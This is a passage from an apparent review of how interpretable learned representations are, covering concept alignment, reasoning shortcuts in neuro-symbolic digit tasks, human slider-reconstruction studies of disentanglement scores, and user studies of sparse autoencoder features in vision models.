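They also define alignment for blocks of variables, since people can often read several variables together. A code may give an object's position in polar coordinates or represent a category by several zeros and a one. Variables can be mixed within a block if the person can anticipate the result, but not across blocks. If z1 and z2 are the horizontal and vertical position of a ball, the mixed code describes position along two slanted axes, and a person might learn to use it. If z1 is position and z2 is brightness, the same formulas combine quantities that people don't think of together, but the MCC is the same in both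 cases.

Imperfect alignment can still be useful. People communicate well without agreeing exactly on what words mean, and a model that sorts apples only needs alignment for the concepts that appear in its explanations. Alignment also doesn't guarantee understanding, because a user may be inattentive or have too much information to take in.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A person who can read every variable may still misjudge how the model uses them. Suppose a model has one variable for the temperature of a piece of metal and another for its colour, both perfectly aligned. A user who raises the temperature variable expects the metal to glow, but if the model has no link from temperature to colour, the colour variable stays the same. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require that, when users can intervene on the model's variables, the effects match those in the users' own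 causal picture.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied a related failure in models that learn concepts from the answers alone. In one of their tasks, a model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Even if the model is built to add its two predicted digits and check whether the result is odd, it can classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still always be right. For example, it classifies 7 and 4 as 1 and 0, whose sum is also odd. This failure is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

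If the model also has to learn the rule, both parts can be wrong and still fit the training data. Suppose the training data contain no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can then read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, subtract the second from the first, and answer "odd" if the result is 1. It gets every training pair right, but it gets 4 and 7 wrong because the result is −1.

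Far more shortcuts are possible when the model also learns the rule. For a small range of digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with the correct rule built in and about 100,000 with a learned rule. A model that uses only two of ten digit symbols needs just four of the 100 entries in its table of answers, so the other 96 can contain anything.

Renaming the symbols is harmless. If a model reads every 3 as 8 and every 8 as 3, and its rule reverses the swap, an evaluator can correct the names afterwards. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore match the learned concepts to the true ones by correlation, then compute an F1 score for the concepts. They test the rule by feeding it the true concepts, reordered according to the matching, and scoring its answers. A separate *collapse* score measures how far the model has merged different concepts.

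The table compares the parity task with one in which the model has to give the sum itself. The sum task has no shortcuts, because a model that merged 7 with 8, for example, could not distinguish 7 + 7 from 7 + 8.

| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Sum: rule | Parity: answers | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, no concept labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
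| Self-explainable network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| DeepProbLog, correct rule built in | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |

On the parity task, all four models answered well despite learning poor concepts, and the learned rules did about as well as guessing. Deep Symbolic Learning had a collapse score of 0.80, which is consistent with using two of the ten symbols. The self-explainable network had a collapse score of 0.01, but its concepts scored 0.49, so keeping the digits apart wasn't enough to produce good concepts.

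Accurate concepts don't guarantee the right rule either. The researchers trained a concept bottleneck model without the even-odd pairs and then tested it on them. Without any concept labels, its answer score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs to 0.01 on the new ones. With labels for every digit, the score still fell from 0.97 to 0.40. It stayed at 0.97 only when they also trained the rule directly on true concepts and answers. A user of the model trained with digit labels alone could correctly read "4" and "7" from its concepts and still predict its answer wrongly.

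### Tests with people

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared recovery scores directly with human performance. Participants used one slider for each learned variable to turn a starting image into a target image. They solved a question when the two images agreed by at least 90%, and they could skip it after trying for 30 seconds.

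The researchers used two datasets with five known factors each, one of small images of shapes and one of curves made by adding a sine wave to a straight line. For each dataset, 15 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, and a model whose sliders were the true factors.

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
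|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | True factors | 1 | 1 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1 | 1 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both datasets, models with higher DCI and MIG scores were easier to use. But the study compared only three models per dataset, and the researchers had chosen two of them as clear examples of an entangled and a disentangled model. The scores were a weaker guide to how much the models differed in difficulty. Both variational autoencoders had a DCI score of 0.40, but participants found the one for shapes much harder to use, while the one for curves seemed hardly more difficult than the true factors.

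Comments from a pilot study with three participants suggest a reason. In the variational autoencoder for shapes, two sliders moved the object diagonally, much like the mixed code for horizontal and vertical position. The participant recognized this but found it confusing. A person can in principle learn to read a mixed block, but this one slowed the participant down. In the curve model, one slider controlled the slope and another the height, and only the wave was hard to control.

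A second task shows how much the result can depend on the test. Participants saw a set of examples and had to say whether one hidden variable was low, medium or high. For the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the entangled autoencoder, whose examples happened to be easy to match by eye, and only 65% with the true factors. With the true factors, they did little better than guessing on rotation and phase, because a full turn looks the same as no turn. The true factors capture both variables perfectly by construction, but participants couldn't read their values from the display.

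Ross and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. Workers solved 73% of questions with a model trained partly on digit labels and 38% with an ordinary autoencoder. Ten other participants described their thoughts aloud, and one of them understood what some sliders did but said there was "not an agreed upon word for it". So people can sometimes use a variable they have no name for, even if they can't easily explain it to others.

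Most later user studies look at features of large vision models, for which a recovery score can't be computed because the true factors aren't known. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about sparse autoencoder features from six vision models. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in words. On a scale where chance is 50, the clicks scored 86 for a model trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size. How well a model performed on other tasks did not predict these scores. Features were easier to interpret if they were active in small areas of the image, or if they came from models that grouped objects into broad categories much as people do.

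Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their understanding. They felt most confident describing features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions.

Colin and colleagues also found that human tests need a null baseline. In an older task, participants saw examples and then chose which of two images activates a feature. When the researchers replaced the most informative examples with nearly uninformative ones, participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, mainly by ruling out the wrong image. Subtracting these baselines reversed the published ranking of the two models.

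Some evaluators use a score in place of human judges. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each neuron by the similarity of the images that activate it, and checks the scores against human judgements in 1,000 questions. People agreed with the score in 55.7% of cases when two neurons had nearly the same score, and in 93.5% when the scores were far apart. However, a high score doesn't show that a neuron matches a true factor.

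*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a recovery test. It matches features to labelled concepts and checks the matches with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. Autoencoders of moderate size did best on this test, and those with very many features could do worse. For recommendation models, *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) reports a positive relation between disentanglement and interpretability, but it measures interpretability by computing how much each input contributes to a variable rather than by asking people.

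Visual inspection can also contradict a recovery score. In *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), models with almost perfect BetaVAE scores had generally learned only about two of five factors well. This is unsurprising, since the mixed code also gets a perfect BetaVAE score.

### Readable representations with low scores

A low MCC or DCI score doesn't show that people can't understand a representation. Someone who knows that a code is a linear mixture can undo the mixing with a few labels. The mixed code has a DCI disentanglement of only 0.08, but three labelled images are enough to unmix it if there is no noise. If z = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the codes (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the person can work out the weights and then read position and brightness from any other code.

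The person can also translate the rest of the model into the true variables. Suppose the model's answer depends on 2·ẑ1 − ẑ2. This expression equals 3·z1, so the answer depends only on position, even though both learned variables seem to matter.

The number of labels needed to read the factors from a code depends on how the code mixes them. For ten factors, a linear map with a constant added requires at least 11 labelled examples. Marconato and colleagues estimate that for ℓ binary concepts, an arbitrary invertible map may require up to 2^ℓ examples, which is 1,024 for ten concepts, whereas an aligned code requires a number proportional to ℓ. The equivalence class can therefore be a better guide than the MCC to how hard a code is to read. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, cite several results that guarantee recovery of concepts only up to a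 linear map. Their own theorem guarantees recovery up to reordering and a separate transformation of each concept, if the classes in the data differ enough in the concepts they involve. A representation recovered only up to a linear map can still be readable, but reading it takes more labels.

Real codes are noisier than this example and seldom exactly linear. The linear maps that Fokkema and colleagues fitted to rendered images were still poor with 10,000 labels, so in that case a few labels would not have made the code readable. An evaluator can check whether a few labels are enough by fitting the map on them and testing it on new images. Maps other than linear ones are also worth trying. For example, the scrambled hue has a correlation of −0.02 with hue, but a person can read it using a table with ten rows, one for each band.
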